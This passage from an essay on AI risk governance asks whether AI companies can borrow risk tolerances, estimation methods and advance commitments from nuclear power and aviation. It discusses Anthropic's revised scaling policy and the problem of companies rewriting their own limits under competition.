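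The companies have a point about coordination, because no single company can enforce a limit on total risk. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that one company's safeguards do less good if others have none, which is why they want common thresholds. Anthropic has since partly separated assessing a risk from deciding how to respond to it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company is supposed to be candid about a model's absolute risk in the risk reports it introduced in 2026, even when the model's marginal risk is small. Its response to that risk still depends partly on its competitors.

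### The number, the method and the duty to decide in advance

People who say that AI should learn from nuclear power or aviation may have three different conclusions in mind, and each needs different support.

| What AI would borrow | What has to be true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The number | All four premises, with a suitable unit | The yearly chance of a disaster with 1,000 deaths must stay below 1 in 100,000 |
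| The method | Analysts can break at least some disasters into steps and estimate them | A company models a cyberattack step by step and publishes its estimates |
| The duty to decide in advance | A company would be tempted to adjust its limit after seeing the result | A company announces which findings would stop a release before it tests the model |

Borrowing a tolerance from another industry is hardest to justify where risk estimates are least reliable, as with loss of control. It is easier to justify for cyberattacks, and easiest where a model becomes part of a system that already has a risk limit. Even a number that can't be verified can have some use as a ceiling, because if a company's own leaders estimate a risk thousands of times higher than any other industry accepts, better measurement is unlikely to bring the estimate down to an accepted level.

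Borrowing another industry's method for estimating risk requires less agreement than borrowing its tolerances, because people can estimate a risk together while disagreeing about how much of it to accept. Jackson and colleagues describe a version for AI, by Wisakanto and colleagues, in which assessors trace paths forward from what a system can do and backward from the harms it might cause, and record their assumptions. A company that expresses different risks in the same unit can also find inconsistencies in its own rules, such as tolerating ten times as many expected deaths from cyberattacks as from biological weapons.

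The objections raised in Paris count against adopting another industry's number and, to a lesser extent, its method. They hardly affect the duty to decide in advance what risk is unacceptable, which a company can do and announce even when data is sparse. Koessler and colleagues defend this duty by arguing that a company with a finished model has strong reasons to find its risk acceptable, whatever the estimate.

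The best evidence against the duty is Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause, which the company attributed to competition. Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made its original commitments, advocated the change. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks making specific commitments is a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. A company that commits early can easily choose the wrong tests or safeguards.

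A limit on risk is less likely to become outdated than a list of safeguards, because the company can change how it meets the limit. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main advantages of risk thresholds. But a risk limit would not have solved Anthropic's problem with competition, since a company that can rewrite its own policy can raise the limit as easily as it can drop a promise to pause. An aircraft manufacturer can't revise the FAA's rules when a rival gets ahead. For a risk limit to bind an AI company in the same way, someone other than the company would have to control changes to it.
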